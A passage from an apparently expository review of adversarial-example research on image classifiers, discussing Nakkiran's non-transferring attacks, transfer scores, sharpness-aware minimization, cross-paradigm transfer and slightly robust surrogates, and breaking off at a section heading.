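Yang and colleagues stopped attacks from transferring by changing how the networks train. In 2019 Nakkiran got a similar result by changing the attack instead. If shared non-robust features cause transfer, an attack that fools only one network should leave those features mostly intact, and a new network trained on the resulting examples should learn little from them.

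### Fooling one network and sparing ten

Nakkiran's starting point was that the gradient PGD follows has two parts. One part adds features of the intended class, such as a bluer background for "plane". The other exploits quirks of the attacked network. To get rid of the first part, we need to know which changes other networks respond to, so Nakkiran included other networks in the attack:

1. Train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. This is the network to attack, f.
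2. Train ten more ResNet-18s from fresh random weights.
3. Take a picture x with correct label y and choose an intended class t.
4. Compute the gradient of f's loss for t, and the average gradient of the ten other networks' losses for y.
5. Add the two gradients, take a small step against the sum, and pull the picture back within the perturbation budget.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5.

The attack therefore minimises

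L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

which is low only if f predicts the intended class while the other ten still give the correct one. Nakkiran then tried the results on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the attack.

| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% |
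| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

It's no surprise that the ten networks resist an attack designed to spare them. The new network is more interesting, because ten ResNet-18s were apparently enough to predict what another one would ignore. That suggests that ResNet-18s have a lot in common, as the hypothesis requires. (The rates count only the intended class, so they don't show how often the new network made some other mistake.)

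An attacker seems to have many ways to fool a model without using the shared features. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched around CIFAR-10 test images for mutually perpendicular directions in which a small change alters the network's label. For a standard network, the changes were still hard to see after about 50 such directions.

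Nakkiran tested only one architecture. Wang and colleagues used a similar loss to fool one architecture but not another. On CIFAR-10, it cut the share of adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 that also fooled VGG16 from 74.78% to 1.24%, while 99.55% still fooled ResNet-50. But the loss included the same VGG16 network they tested. When they used stand-ins for the networks they wanted to avoid fooling, the lowest success rate they reported against those networks was 5.26%.

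### What a new network learns from these examples

Nakkiran next repeated the D_det experiment with these examples.

| Attack used to build the set | Accuracy with correct test labels | Accuracy with shifted test labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The network trained on the non-transferring examples learned to match what a person sees in the images to the wrong labels. The same thing happened when Ilyas and colleagues built D_det from a robust network.

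We can reproduce the pattern in the two-feature example by adding feature 3, the useless measurement from Goh's contaminated feature. Suppose the attacked model has accidentally learned to use it and has weights (1, 40, 40), while other models have weights (1, 40, 0). If the attacker moves feature 3 by 0.2 against the label, the attacked model's accuracy falls from 95.2% to 15.9%, while the other models stay at 98.7%.

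Now the attacker swaps the labels and trains a new model on the altered pictures. Features 1 and 2 still point to the old class, and feature 3 points to the new one, so the best weights are (−1, −40, 80). On ordinary pictures, feature 3 contributes only noise, and the model is 13.8% accurate, or 86.2% if we swap the test labels too.

The 2.5% and 2.8% scores are slightly biased measures of what the perturbations contain. Nakkiran's loss pushes the other ten networks toward the original class, so the attack may strengthen features of that class, and every such feature lowers the score in D_det. Random labels avoid this problem because the original class no longer predicts the label. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford and colleagues tested Nakkiran's attack with both kinds of labels. A new network scored 7.8% with the fixed rule and 11.3% with random labels, compared with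 33.4% and 62.0% in their ordinary D_det and D_rand replications. The 11.3% is close to chance, so the perturbations seem to contain almost nothing useful about the intended class.

This also counts against another interpretation of Nakkiran's result. Waseda and colleagues suggest that such examples might fool only one model because models use non-robust features differently. If so, the attacked features would still be useful, and a new network should have been able to learn from them.

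### The reply about the trend line

Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the experiment and added Nakkiran's dataset to their graph of learnability and transfer for five architectures. They reported that the new point falls on the trend line, which in their view further strengthens the link between transfer and useful features.

They have a point, but the original five dots vary the architecture under a fixed attack, while the new one varies the attack. The new dot also lies far from the others, near zero on both measures. It shows that both measures can fall to near zero together, but it does little to explain why VGG-16 scores lower than ResNet-50.

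The experiment also tests only one direction of the link. Nakkiran searched for attacks that don't transfer and found that a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. A counterexample to the hypothesis would be an attack that transfers well but still leaves a network trained on it with nothing useful, and a search for non-transferring attacks can't find one.

### Vulnerable networks without vulnerable features

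Nakkiran's "adversarial squares" dataset has no obvious weakness for an attacker to exploit. Each picture is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and all black (−1) or all white (+1), apart from random noise of up to 0.1 in every pixel. One label in ten is wrong. A simple linear classifier can tell black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9.

Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures. The network was robust after one pass through the data. By the time it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change its prediction on almost every test picture.

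Both the wrong labels and the pixel noise are necessary. If the labels were all correct, training wouldn't push the network to distinguish one white picture from another. Without pixel noise, the white pictures would be identical and the network couldn't distinguish them. With both, the network must give different answers to pictures that differ only by noise, so its output has to change steeply over tiny distances, which an attacker can exploit.

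Later work supports the mechanism. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that fitting randomly flipped labels guarantees vulnerability once the training set is large enough, although natural labelling errors did less harm than random ones in its experiments. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that overfitting noise can make a model vulnerable even when the true model is robust. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (*How benign is benign overfitting?*, 2020) found wrong labels in MNIST and CIFAR, some of which robust networks failed to fit, but removing the noisy labels wasn't enough to make networks robust.

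Engstrom and colleagues accepted the squares as a demonstration of World 1 bugs. They also pointed out that standard networks stay robust on the squares if no labels are flipped, so the dataset also contributes to the vulnerability.

Nakkiran gave no transfer rates for the squares, and attacks on networks trained on them might well transfer. If two networks memorise the same thousand wrong labels, their outputs could change sharply near the same inputs. The networks would then share a vulnerability because they share a training set, even though no useful feature was involved. Any method that identifies bugs by their failure to transfer would miss such bugs.

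### Scoring an attack by its effect on copies

Crawford and colleagues wanted to know how many *ordinary* adversarial examples are bugs. They scored each one with four retrained copies of the attacked network. For an adversarial example x′, made from a picture x with label y and classified as t, the score is

JS( f̃(x), f̃(x′) ) / D(y, t).

f̃ is the average output of the four copies. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. D(y, t) is the average distance between unaltered pictures of the two classes. A score of 1 means that the attack shifted the copies' output as much as replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog would on average.

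If there are two classes and the copies usually give the correct one a probability of 95%, an attack that lowers this to 90% scores about 0.10. One that lowers it to 60% scores about 0.44, even though the copies still answer correctly. The score can therefore register a shared response to an attack that a transfer rate would count as a failure.

They attacked a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with 100-step targeted PGD and counted the successful examples that scored below 0.10. They repeated the test on a network trained with sharpness-aware minimization, a method described below.

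| ℓ∞ budget | Standard: accuracy under attack | Standard: share below 0.10 | Sharpness-aware: accuracy under attack | Sharpness-aware: share below 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The standard network's falling share is slightly misleading because weak attacks succeed on few pictures. The network classified 94.1% of unaltered pictures correctly, so low-scoring examples made up roughly 18% of all test pictures at 1/255, 36% at 3/255, 14% at 5/255 and almost none at 8/255.

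Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs often need smaller changes than features do, and that PGD favours features once the budget is large enough to change them. This fits Nakkiran's view that standard PGD finds features even though bugs are abundant. It also means that the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is poorly suited to finding bugs in a standard network. In an adversarially trained network, whose features are harder to change, 36.6% of successful examples still scored below 0.10 at that budget.

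However, an attack can change the features and still get a low score at a small budget. Suppose an attack lowers the margin, which is the gap between a network's raw scores for the correct class and the rival class, by 2 in every network. The attacked network has a margin of only 1.5 on this picture, so its answer flips. The copies have a margin of 6, so their probability for the correct class falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%. The score is about 0.07, which would count as a bug, even though the attack lowered every network's margin by the same amount. Some of the 64.3% at 1/255 may be cases like this.

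### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. At each step, it finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss, computes the gradient at the changed weights, and uses that gradient to update the original weights, without altering the training images.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, found that SAM also gives some robustness. Under an ℓ2 budget of 32/255, accuracy rose from 3.4% with a standard optimiser to 25.4% with SAM, and ordinary accuracy rose too, from 76.0% to 78.7%. (Adversarial training did much better under attack, at 57.5%, but lowered ordinary accuracy to 64.2%.)

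They argued that SAM makes networks rely more on robust features, and proved this for a simple linear model. The proven effect is tiny. SAM raises the relative weight on the robust feature by a fraction of about ⅔ε², where ε is the size of the weight change. For ε = 0.1, that is less than 1%. A deep network may behave differently, but the theorem doesn't explain a jump of 22 percentage points.

Crawford and colleagues argue instead that SAM mainly removes bugs. At 1/255, it cut the low-scoring share of successful attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%. They don't give the SAM network's ordinary accuracy with these figures, but if it was also about 94%, low-scoring examples fell from about 18% of all test pictures to 4%, while other successful attacks stayed near 10%. On that assumption, nearly all the protection at this budget was against low-scoring examples. The effect was even clearer on SVHN, a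 collection of house-number photographs, where the low-scoring share fell from 34.7% to 0.2% at 3/255.

The researchers also measured how large a change the attacker needs to alter features. The attack followed the gradients of the copies and stopped when it fooled the network under test. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 length of the change was 0.38 for both the standard and SAM networks and 1.61 for an adversarially trained one. By this measure, the SAM network's features were as fragile as the standard network's.

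If that is right, attacks built on a SAM network should transfer better, since fewer of them would depend on quirks. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon had already found this in *Going Further* (2023), using the same SAM setting. They built examples on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255 and tried them on ten other networks. SAM raised the average success rate from 56.1% to 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 17.8% to 48.8% on ImageNet. Gubri and colleagues think that ordinary training ends in sharp minima where a network's representation is too specific to transfer well. Better learning of useful features probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the same setting lowered a ResNet-18's ordinary accuracy on ImageNet from 69.84% to 67.89%.

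These two studies measure slightly different kinds of sharpness. Gubri and colleagues measured how the loss changes with the weights, while Crawford and colleagues plotted how it changes with the pixels and found sharper minima around bugs than around examples that change features. Paiton and colleagues also measured curvature in pixel space, and found that a network's decision boundary is more curved near adversarial images than between pairs of test images, and that adversarial training flattens it. Their result is consistent with the account but doesn't test it, because they didn't separate adversarial examples that transfer from those that don't.

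### Is the score circular?

The score measures transfer, so it can't show that changing features causes transfer. It counts anything that shifts the copies as a feature. For example, if all five networks had memorised the same wrong labels, an attack that exploited this memorisation would score high. The SAM measurement has the same weakness, because an attack that follows the copies' gradients and fools another network is a transfer attack.

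The learnability results avoid this circularity. A new network trained on relabelled images has to classify ordinary test images, which it can't do by sharing a useless quirk with another model. The 11.3% and 7.8% results are therefore evidence that non-transferring examples lack useful features.

Crawford and colleagues also ran a test that involves only the attacked network. They had trained this network with data augmentation, which should teach it to rely on features that survive small random changes to the image. They then applied the same kinds of changes to adversarial examples built with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

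| Examples | Still in the intended class | Back in the original class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PGD | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 3.9% | 85.7% |

The difference is very large, and the measurement doesn't involve a second network. Confidence may still explain some of it. PGD uses its whole perturbation budget to raise the attacked network's confidence in the intended class, while Nakkiran's attack also has to keep the other networks' predictions correct. Its examples may therefore end up closer to the decision boundary, where a small rotation could push them back across. Comparing examples with equal confidence would settle this.

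Both tests used examples designed not to transfer, so they don't show that low-scoring examples from ordinary PGD are also bugs. To find out, we could sort ordinary PGD examples by score, relabel them with their intended classes, and train one network on the low-scoring group and another on an equally large high-scoring group. If the scores identify bugs, the first network should do little better than one trained on random labels.

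### What four copies can miss

The score works only if the copies resemble the attacked network, which is a reasonable assumption for ResNets. Somepalli and colleagues found that SAM raised the agreement between pairs of ResNet-18s from 83.74% to 87.22%. Small vision transformers agreed with each other less, and SAM barely changed that, so both the score and the SAM result may depend on the architecture.

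Even copies with the same architecture can all miss a useful feature. If only one training run in five learns it, there is a 41% chance that none of the four copies has it, and an attack on that feature would look like a bug. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained are an extreme case. An ensemble of the others would label most attacks on any one of them as bugs, even if those attacks changed useful features.

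A high score shows that other ResNet-50s respond to the change, but a VGG or a transformer may not. To predict transfer to those networks, we would have to add them to the ensemble, and then we would be measuring transfer directly.

Wang and colleagues found a way to predict transfer without running the target models on each new example. They built attacks on ResNet-50, recorded whether each one fooled VGG16, DenseNet-121, both or neither, and trained classifiers to predict the outcome from the perturbation alone. With a separate classifier for each image class, accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. A perturbation therefore contains information about which architectures it will fool, but the experiment doesn't show whether that information consists of useful features of the data or quirks shared by networks of one design.

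## Do models trained with different objectives share the same non-robust features?

The networks compared so far all learned from labels. A network can also learn from unlabelled pictures, and if non-robust features belong to the data, it might pick up the same ones. Li and colleagues tested this in 2023 by comparing supervised classification with three self-supervised training paradigms:

- **Contrastive learning** trains a network to represent two altered copies of one picture alike and different pictures differently.
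- **Masked-image modelling** hides patches of a picture and trains a network to fill them in.
- **Diffusion models** learn to remove noise that someone has added to a picture.

None of these produces a classifier directly, so Li and colleagues froze each trained network (the encoder) and used labelled pictures to train a single linear layer, called a linear probe, on its outputs.

### Usefulness under four paradigms

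They define a feature g as a filter that turns a picture x into another picture, g(x), which keeps only that feature. Its usefulness under a training paradigm T is the accuracy of a linear probe after the encoder has trained on filtered pictures. Since some paradigms give better classifiers than others even on ordinary pictures, they divide by the ordinary accuracy:

relative usefulness(g, T) = (accuracy after training on g(x)) / (accuracy after training on x).

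A feature that gives 40% accuracy where ordinary pictures give 80% has a relative usefulness of 0.5. The cross-paradigm score is the feature's lowest relative usefulness across the four paradigms, and a feature counts as truly useful only if this score is high.

Li and colleagues used D_R and D_NR as the filtered pictures. These are rebuilt images that keep the features of a supervised network, a robust one for D_R and a standard one for D_NR. They ran the test on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

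| Training images | Masked-image | Contrastive | Diffusion | Supervised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, robust features | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust features | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.914 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust features | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features | 0.134 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.645 |

On CIFAR-10, the worst case is 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones, even though supervised networks learned slightly more from the non-robust images. For Tiny-ImageNet, Li and colleagues give worst cases of 0.672 and 0.134, but the lowest values in their table are 0.691 and 0.074, which are further apart.

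### Why a self-supervised network might ignore these features

The experiment doesn't quite follow the definition, because the images in D_NR contain more than non-robust features. Each one still shows the random photograph it was built from, with an added perturbation of ℓ2 norm at most 0.5. Supervised training encourages a network to ignore the photograph, since only the perturbation predicts the labels. A self-supervised encoder is trained without labels and can do well at its task by learning the visible content alone.

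By a rough estimate, the perturbation matters little in masked-image modelling. A change of length 0.5, spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, has an average square of about 0.00008, while the values have a variance of roughly 0.06. An encoder that reconstructed everything except the perturbation would miss only about 0.1% of the variation.

The same thing happens in the two-feature example. An encoder that keeps only the feature with the larger total variance keeps feature 1 (variance 2) over feature 2 (variance 0.0125), although feature 2 predicts the label better. In a counterpart of D_NR, feature 2 matches the label and feature 1 comes from a random picture. The encoder still keeps feature 1, so the probe is 50% accurate. If a filter had removed feature 1 completely, as the definition requires, the encoder would have kept feature 2 and the probe would have been 97.7% accurate.

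In the robust images, by contrast, the visible content matches the label, because Li and colleagues put no limit on the size of the change when they built D_R. The table therefore compares visible features that match the label to faint features that compete with unrelated visible content.

Another of their experiments reduces this problem by reversing the direction. They built non-robust images from a contrastive encoder, again starting from random photographs. A new contrastive encoder trained on these images reached 41.8% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, while a new supervised network reached 22.2%. The supervised network was trained with the labels, so its training favored features that predicted them. Its low score is better evidence of a real difference between the paradigms than anything in the table, though it is still about twice what guessing would give.

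Li and colleagues report an ordinary accuracy of 78.5% for a contrastive model elsewhere in the paper. If the same figure applies here, the table's relative usefulness of 0.433 means that a contrastive encoder reached about 34% accuracy by learning from a supervised network's non-robust features. That is nearly as high as the 41.8% reached by learning from those of another contrastive encoder. Much of the low score therefore seems to come from the difficulty of learning any faint feature by contrastive training.

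They also built images from masked-image and diffusion models, this time starting from noise. Even new encoders of the same kind learned little from these images (22.2% for masked-image and 31.1% for diffusion), so there was little to transfer. A contrastive encoder trained on the masked-image model's features scored 21.7%, almost the same as a new masked-image model.

### Transfer between paradigms

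If different training paradigms teach networks to use different non-robust features, attacks should transfer poorly between paradigms. Li and colleagues built adversarial examples on six CIFAR-10 classifiers and tested each set on all six. Three classifiers were supervised networks (a ResNet, a DenseNet and an Inception network), and the other three were linear probes on a contrastive, a masked-image and a diffusion encoder. Adversarial examples transferred well among the supervised networks and poorly between paradigms. Li and colleagues concluded that the paradigm affects transfer much more than the architecture does.

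The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. All three supervised networks were convolutional, while the masked-image encoder was a small vision transformer and the diffusion model was a U-Net, which shrinks and then re-enlarges the picture. For those two, both the architecture and the training paradigm changed. Only the contrastive and supervised ResNets come close to isolating the effect of the paradigm. The main text lists both as ResNet-50, but the appendix lists a ResNet-18 for contrastive learning, so even these two may have differed in size.

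Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, tested the effect of architecture much more broadly. They measured transfer between pairs drawn from 69 ImageNet classifiers and found that, of 13 design choices, the basic type of network (convolutional, transformer or MLP-Mixer) best predicted it. They left out models with unusual training methods, so the study can't show whether architecture or training paradigm matters more. But the results suggest that Li and colleagues would have found weaker transfer within the supervised group if they had included a transformer.

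Li and colleagues also attacked one network's contrastive loss and measured the effect on its classification loss, then did the reverse. Raising one loss had little effect on the other. They took this as more evidence that adversarial examples don't transfer between paradigms, but both losses use the same encoder and therefore the same features. An attack on one loss can fail to raise the other simply because the two losses respond to different changes in those features.

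An ablation makes this clearer. Without an attack, the contrastive model classified 78.5% of images correctly.

| What the attack changes | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- |
| Full contrastive loss | 70.3% |
| Contrastive loss without augmentation or the extra layers used in training | 59.8% |
| Distance from the original picture's representation | 33.2% |
| Classification loss | 0.8% |

Attacking the representation harmed classification far more than attacking the full contrastive loss did. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the divide between paradigms is "not absolute" and that a suitable attack can narrow it.

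### Shortcuts or features?

Some researchers describe non-robust features as shortcuts tied to a training paradigm and compare them with backdoors. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a meaningless mark to the training pictures of one class, such as cats, and the network learns to associate the mark with that class. The mark predicts the label very well in training, but it isn't a real feature of cats.

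Unlike a non-robust feature, a backdoor mark predicts the label only because someone put it there. Networks trained on relabelled adversarial images can classify unaltered photographs, so the features they learned must exist in those photographs too. A feature can be a shortcut, in the sense that only some objectives lead networks to use it, and still be useful by Ilyas and colleagues' definition.

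Requiring a feature to work under *every* paradigm would also exclude features that people use. Contrastive training often changes a picture's colours at random, which teaches the encoder to ignore colour. If one such encoder ignored colour completely, colour would fail the worst-case test, even though it helps people tell a ripe tomato from an unripe one.

The results do challenge the claim that "any two models" are likely to learn similar non-robust features. The argument for that claim relies on a loss that rewards features for predicting labels. Self-supervised losses don't use labels, so the argument doesn't cover encoders trained with them. It applies only to the probe, which can use only the features that the encoder supplies. This suggests that the hypothesis holds best for models with a common objective, and that attacks transfer between other models to the extent that their features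 happen to overlap.

### How much transfer crosses the divide?

The overlap in non-robust features can be large. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (Rando, Naimi and colleagues, 2022) compared supervised networks with networks trained by DINO, a self-supervised method that teaches one copy of a network to match another copy's output for a different view of the same picture. The attacks used PGD on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). ViT-B is a larger vision transformer than ViT-S.

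| Surrogate | Target model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO ViT-S | DINO ViT-B | 77.9% | 12.5% |
| DINO ViT-B | Supervised ViT-B | 80.2% | 31.4% |
| Supervised ViT-B | DINO ViT-B | 77.9% | 47.8% |
| Supervised ViT-B | Supervised ResNet-50 | 75.7% | 59.7% |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | Supervised ViT-B | 80.2% | 74.9% |

Transfer was strongest between models that shared both a training paradigm and an architecture. Changing only the paradigm reduced transfer less than changing only the architecture, which is the opposite of what Li and colleagues concluded. The comparison covers only a few models, but it includes a matched pair of transformers, which the CIFAR-10 experiment lacked.

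Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, found strong transfer from masked-image models as well. They trained a network to generate perturbations that change a surrogate's internal representation of a picture as much as possible. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, perturbations aimed at a masked-image transformer fooled a supervised ResNet-50 on 78.1% of pictures and a VGG-16 on 94.4%. Those aimed at a DINO transformer fooled the same two models on 57.6% and 86.5%.

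Both self-supervised surrogates also did better than a supervised transformer under the same attack, on every target model. If networks shared non-robust features only within a paradigm, the supervised surrogate should have done best. The type of attack probably matters a lot, since the ablation by Li and colleagues also found that attacking the representation did more damage than attacking the self-supervised loss. A supervised transformer surrogate fooled the ResNet-50 on 74.3% of pictures with a different generator attack, so this comparison of surrogates doesn't establish that self-supervised networks share *more* features with supervised ones.

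Image-text encoders such as CLIP, which learn to match pictures with their captions, give mixed results. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) used surrogates with the same architecture but different training to attack systems built on CLIP. Attacks made on surrogates trained for classification transferred much less well than attacks made on surrogates trained on image-text pairs, which suggests that the training objective affects which features models share. However, fine-tuning CLIP's own encoder on ImageNet classification could make it an even stronger surrogate, so learning from labels doesn't necessarily remove the shared features. Image-text encoders also usually train on different pictures than classifiers do, which could explain part of the gap.

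*Set-level Guidance Attack* (2023) compared ALBEF and TCL, two image-text models with the same architecture but different training objectives. Adversarial examples built on one model fooled the other less often. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the two models rely on different non-robust features, because attacks usually lose some of their success even between two copies of a model trained in the same way, as they did between Nakkiran's ResNet-18s.

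Other studies found that attacks on CLIP transfer more widely. *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (2023) built adversarial examples on two CLIP models with a budget of 16/255, and these also disrupted DINOv2, a later self-supervised model in the DINO family. The study measured whether the models could still recognise unfamiliar kinds of picture, but not whether they made the same classification mistake. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) uses CLIP surrogates to build single perturbations that work on many pictures, and reports that they transfer across datasets, tasks and models.

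In *Backbone is All You Need* (May 2026), Musso, Battocchio and colleagues tested detectors of AI-generated images built on three frozen encoders: CLIP, DINOv2 and Swin. Attacks transferred between the CLIP and Swin detectors about 56% of the time. Attacks built on DINOv2 fooled the CLIP detector 31% of the time and the Swin detector 28%, but attacks built on those two fooled the DINOv2 detector only 8% to 10% of the time.

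When aimed at the DINOv2 detector directly, the same method succeeded only 56% of the time, compared with 99% to 100% for the other two. DINOv2 is harder to fool, which lowers the success of any attack on it, so a low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that it has different non-robust features. Self-supervised networks may often be harder to fool. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared seven self-supervised ResNet-50s with a supervised one on ImageNet. Averaged over several attacks, the supervised network lost 55% of its accuracy. Five of the seven self-supervised networks lost less, between 46% and 53%, while one lost the same and one lost slightly more. A fair test of shared features should therefore compare targets that are equally hard to attack directly.

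### Hand-designed features

The most extreme change of paradigm is to use features that no network learned. The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), a standard example, divides a picture into small cells and measures how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each cell. A conventional classifier uses these measurements as its input rather than the pixels.

Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, tested whether attacks on a neural network also fool classifiers that use HOG features. They built adversarial examples on a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, using ten-step PGD and FGSM, a one-step attack that moves every pixel value by the full budget. They then tested these examples on four conventional classifiers and a small neural network, using eight HOG set-ups. Under FGSM with a budget of 4/255, the conventional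 classifiers lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their accuracy. AlexNet, an older convolutional network that works directly from pixels, lost 14.4%.

At first sight this is remarkable evidence for the hypothesis, since HOG and VGG16 have little in common except the pictures.

One serious weakness of the experiment is that Hsain and colleagues appear to have measured accuracy on the classifiers' own training images. A kernel support vector machine scored 74.3% in the basic HOG set-up but only 33.4% in cross-validation, where the test images are new to the classifier. Much of its accuracy therefore came from memorising the training images, and almost any change to those images might lower it. The linear support vector machine is a fairer case because its two scores were close, at 42.0% and 41.3%. FGSM lowered its accuracy to 27.4% and PGD to 32.5%, so memorisation can't explain the whole effect.

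Hsain and colleagues also had no control with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations. HOG measures small differences in brightness, which random noise changes too. This is a real concern because FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 32 combinations of conventional classifier and HOG set-up, even though PGD was better at fooling VGG16 itself. VGG16's accuracy was about 1% under PGD and 18% under FGSM. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD exploits features specific to VGG16 that HOG discards, while FGSM corrupts the edges that HOG measures. If so, the damage would depend partly on how much an attack disturbs the edges, regardless of which class it pushes the picture toward.

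Their check that the changes were hard to see also gave an odd result. With changes capped at 8/255, they report an average cosine similarity of about 0.83 between the original and altered images, where 1 means the two differ only in overall brightness. For a typical photograph, changes of that size should leave the similarity above 0.99. Either the calculation used something other than the raw images or the changes were larger than stated.

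Targeted attacks would be more informative. If VGG16's perturbations toward "truck" made HOG classifiers predict "truck" much more often than random noise did, both models would have to respond to some of the same class information. Training a HOG classifier on a D_det built from VGG16 would test this even more directly, since relying on the visible edges would push the classifier toward wrong answers on the original test set.

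## Which surrogate models should transfer best if the hypothesis is right?

If the hypothesis is right, an attack exploits features that its surrogate uses, and it works on a target only to the extent that the target uses them too. The best surrogate is then the model whose features most resemble the target's. Architecture and training paradigm affect this resemblance, and robustness should too. Standard models rely on non-robust features that adversarially trained models mostly don't use, so a standard surrogate seems the natural choice for attacking a standard target.

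For linear classifiers under an ℓ2 budget, we can prove that no surrogate beats an exact copy of the target, because the change that lowers a linear model's score the most points directly against its weights. A robust surrogate does badly; in the two-feature example, an attack on the (1, 0) model lowered the (1, 40) model's accuracy only from 98.7% to 98.4%.

If the hypothesis is right, transfer to standard targets should fall steadily as the surrogate becomes more robust. In experiments, it rises at first, often by a lot, and then falls.

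### Slightly robust surrogates

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon reported the rise in two papers in 2021. For the first, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, they adversarially trained a series of ResNets on CIFAR-10 with different ℓ2 budgets. They attacked each one using PGD with a budget of 2, then tested the resulting examples on standard networks with other architectures, such as VGG16 and DenseNet-121. Untargeted attacks worked slightly better when the surrogate's training budget was at most 1/8, with a peak near 1/16. Targeted attacks were largely ineffective when built on a standard ResNet, but a training budget of about 1/16 made them far more successful.

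In the second paper, *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer and colleagues moved to ImageNet, using 1,000 images, one from each class, and giving each a different intended class. The surrogates were ResNet-50s with training budgets from 0 to 5. The attack, a variant of PGD with momentum, random resizing and blurred gradients, ran for 300 steps under an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table gives the share of examples that the target model put in the intended class.

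| Target model | Standard surrogate | Surrogate with ε = 0.1 | Surrogate with ε = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of eight convolutional networks | 43.2% | 72.6% | 57.4% |
| ResNet-50V2 (one of the eight) | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 (one of the eight) | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

ResNet-50V2 was the hardest of the eight targets for a standard ResNet-50 surrogate, although it is a rearranged ResNet-50 and should have been one of the easiest. Differences in training may have contributed. The gain is also very large for ViT and CLIP, which differ most from the surrogate.

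The best amount of robustness depends on both the attack and the target. These figures come from a loss that raises the network's raw score for the intended class. With the more common cross-entropy loss, the average over the eight convolutional networks rose from 12.8% to 53.5% at ε = 0.1 and to 61.2% at ε = 1.

Gubri and colleagues later tested slightly robust surrogates with untargeted attacks and a smaller ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. On ImageNet, their average success rate over ten targets was 49.7%, compared with 17.8% for a standard surrogate. On CIFAR-10 the gain was much smaller, from 56.1% to 62.5%.

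The plain prediction fits the results better when the *target* is robust. Springer and colleagues also attacked networks adversarially trained with ε = 3. Targeted attacks built on a standard surrogate didn't transfer to these networks, but attacks built on more robust surrogates were substantially more successful.

### How robust is "slightly robust"?

Calling these surrogates "robust" is a little misleading, because they were trained against much smaller changes than the attacks made. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Changing each by 16/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 24, roughly 240 times the training limit of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the attack limit of 2 was 32 times the best training limit of 1/16.

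A feature that survives a change of length 0.1 may well reverse under one of length 24, which would make it non-robust for this attack by Ilyas and colleagues' definition. So the finding suggests that the most fragile features contribute less to transfer than somewhat sturdier ones. It doesn't show that transfer depends on features an attacker can't reverse.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* raises a different concern about untargeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, which is that such large changes may simply damage the picture. In its tests, PGD on a robust Swin-B (a vision transformer) fooled four standard classifiers 78.5% of the time on average, while PGD on a standard ResNet-50 fooled the other three 6.2% of the time. With a budget of 4/255, examples built on a robust ResNet-50 fooled a standard ResNet-50 5.6% of the time.

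General damage to the images might explain much of that 78.5%, but it can't explain the targeted results. Damage alone wouldn't be expected to move an image into one chosen class out of 1,000, yet attacks made with slightly robust surrogates did so about 73% of the time on convolutional networks.

### A worked example of the peak

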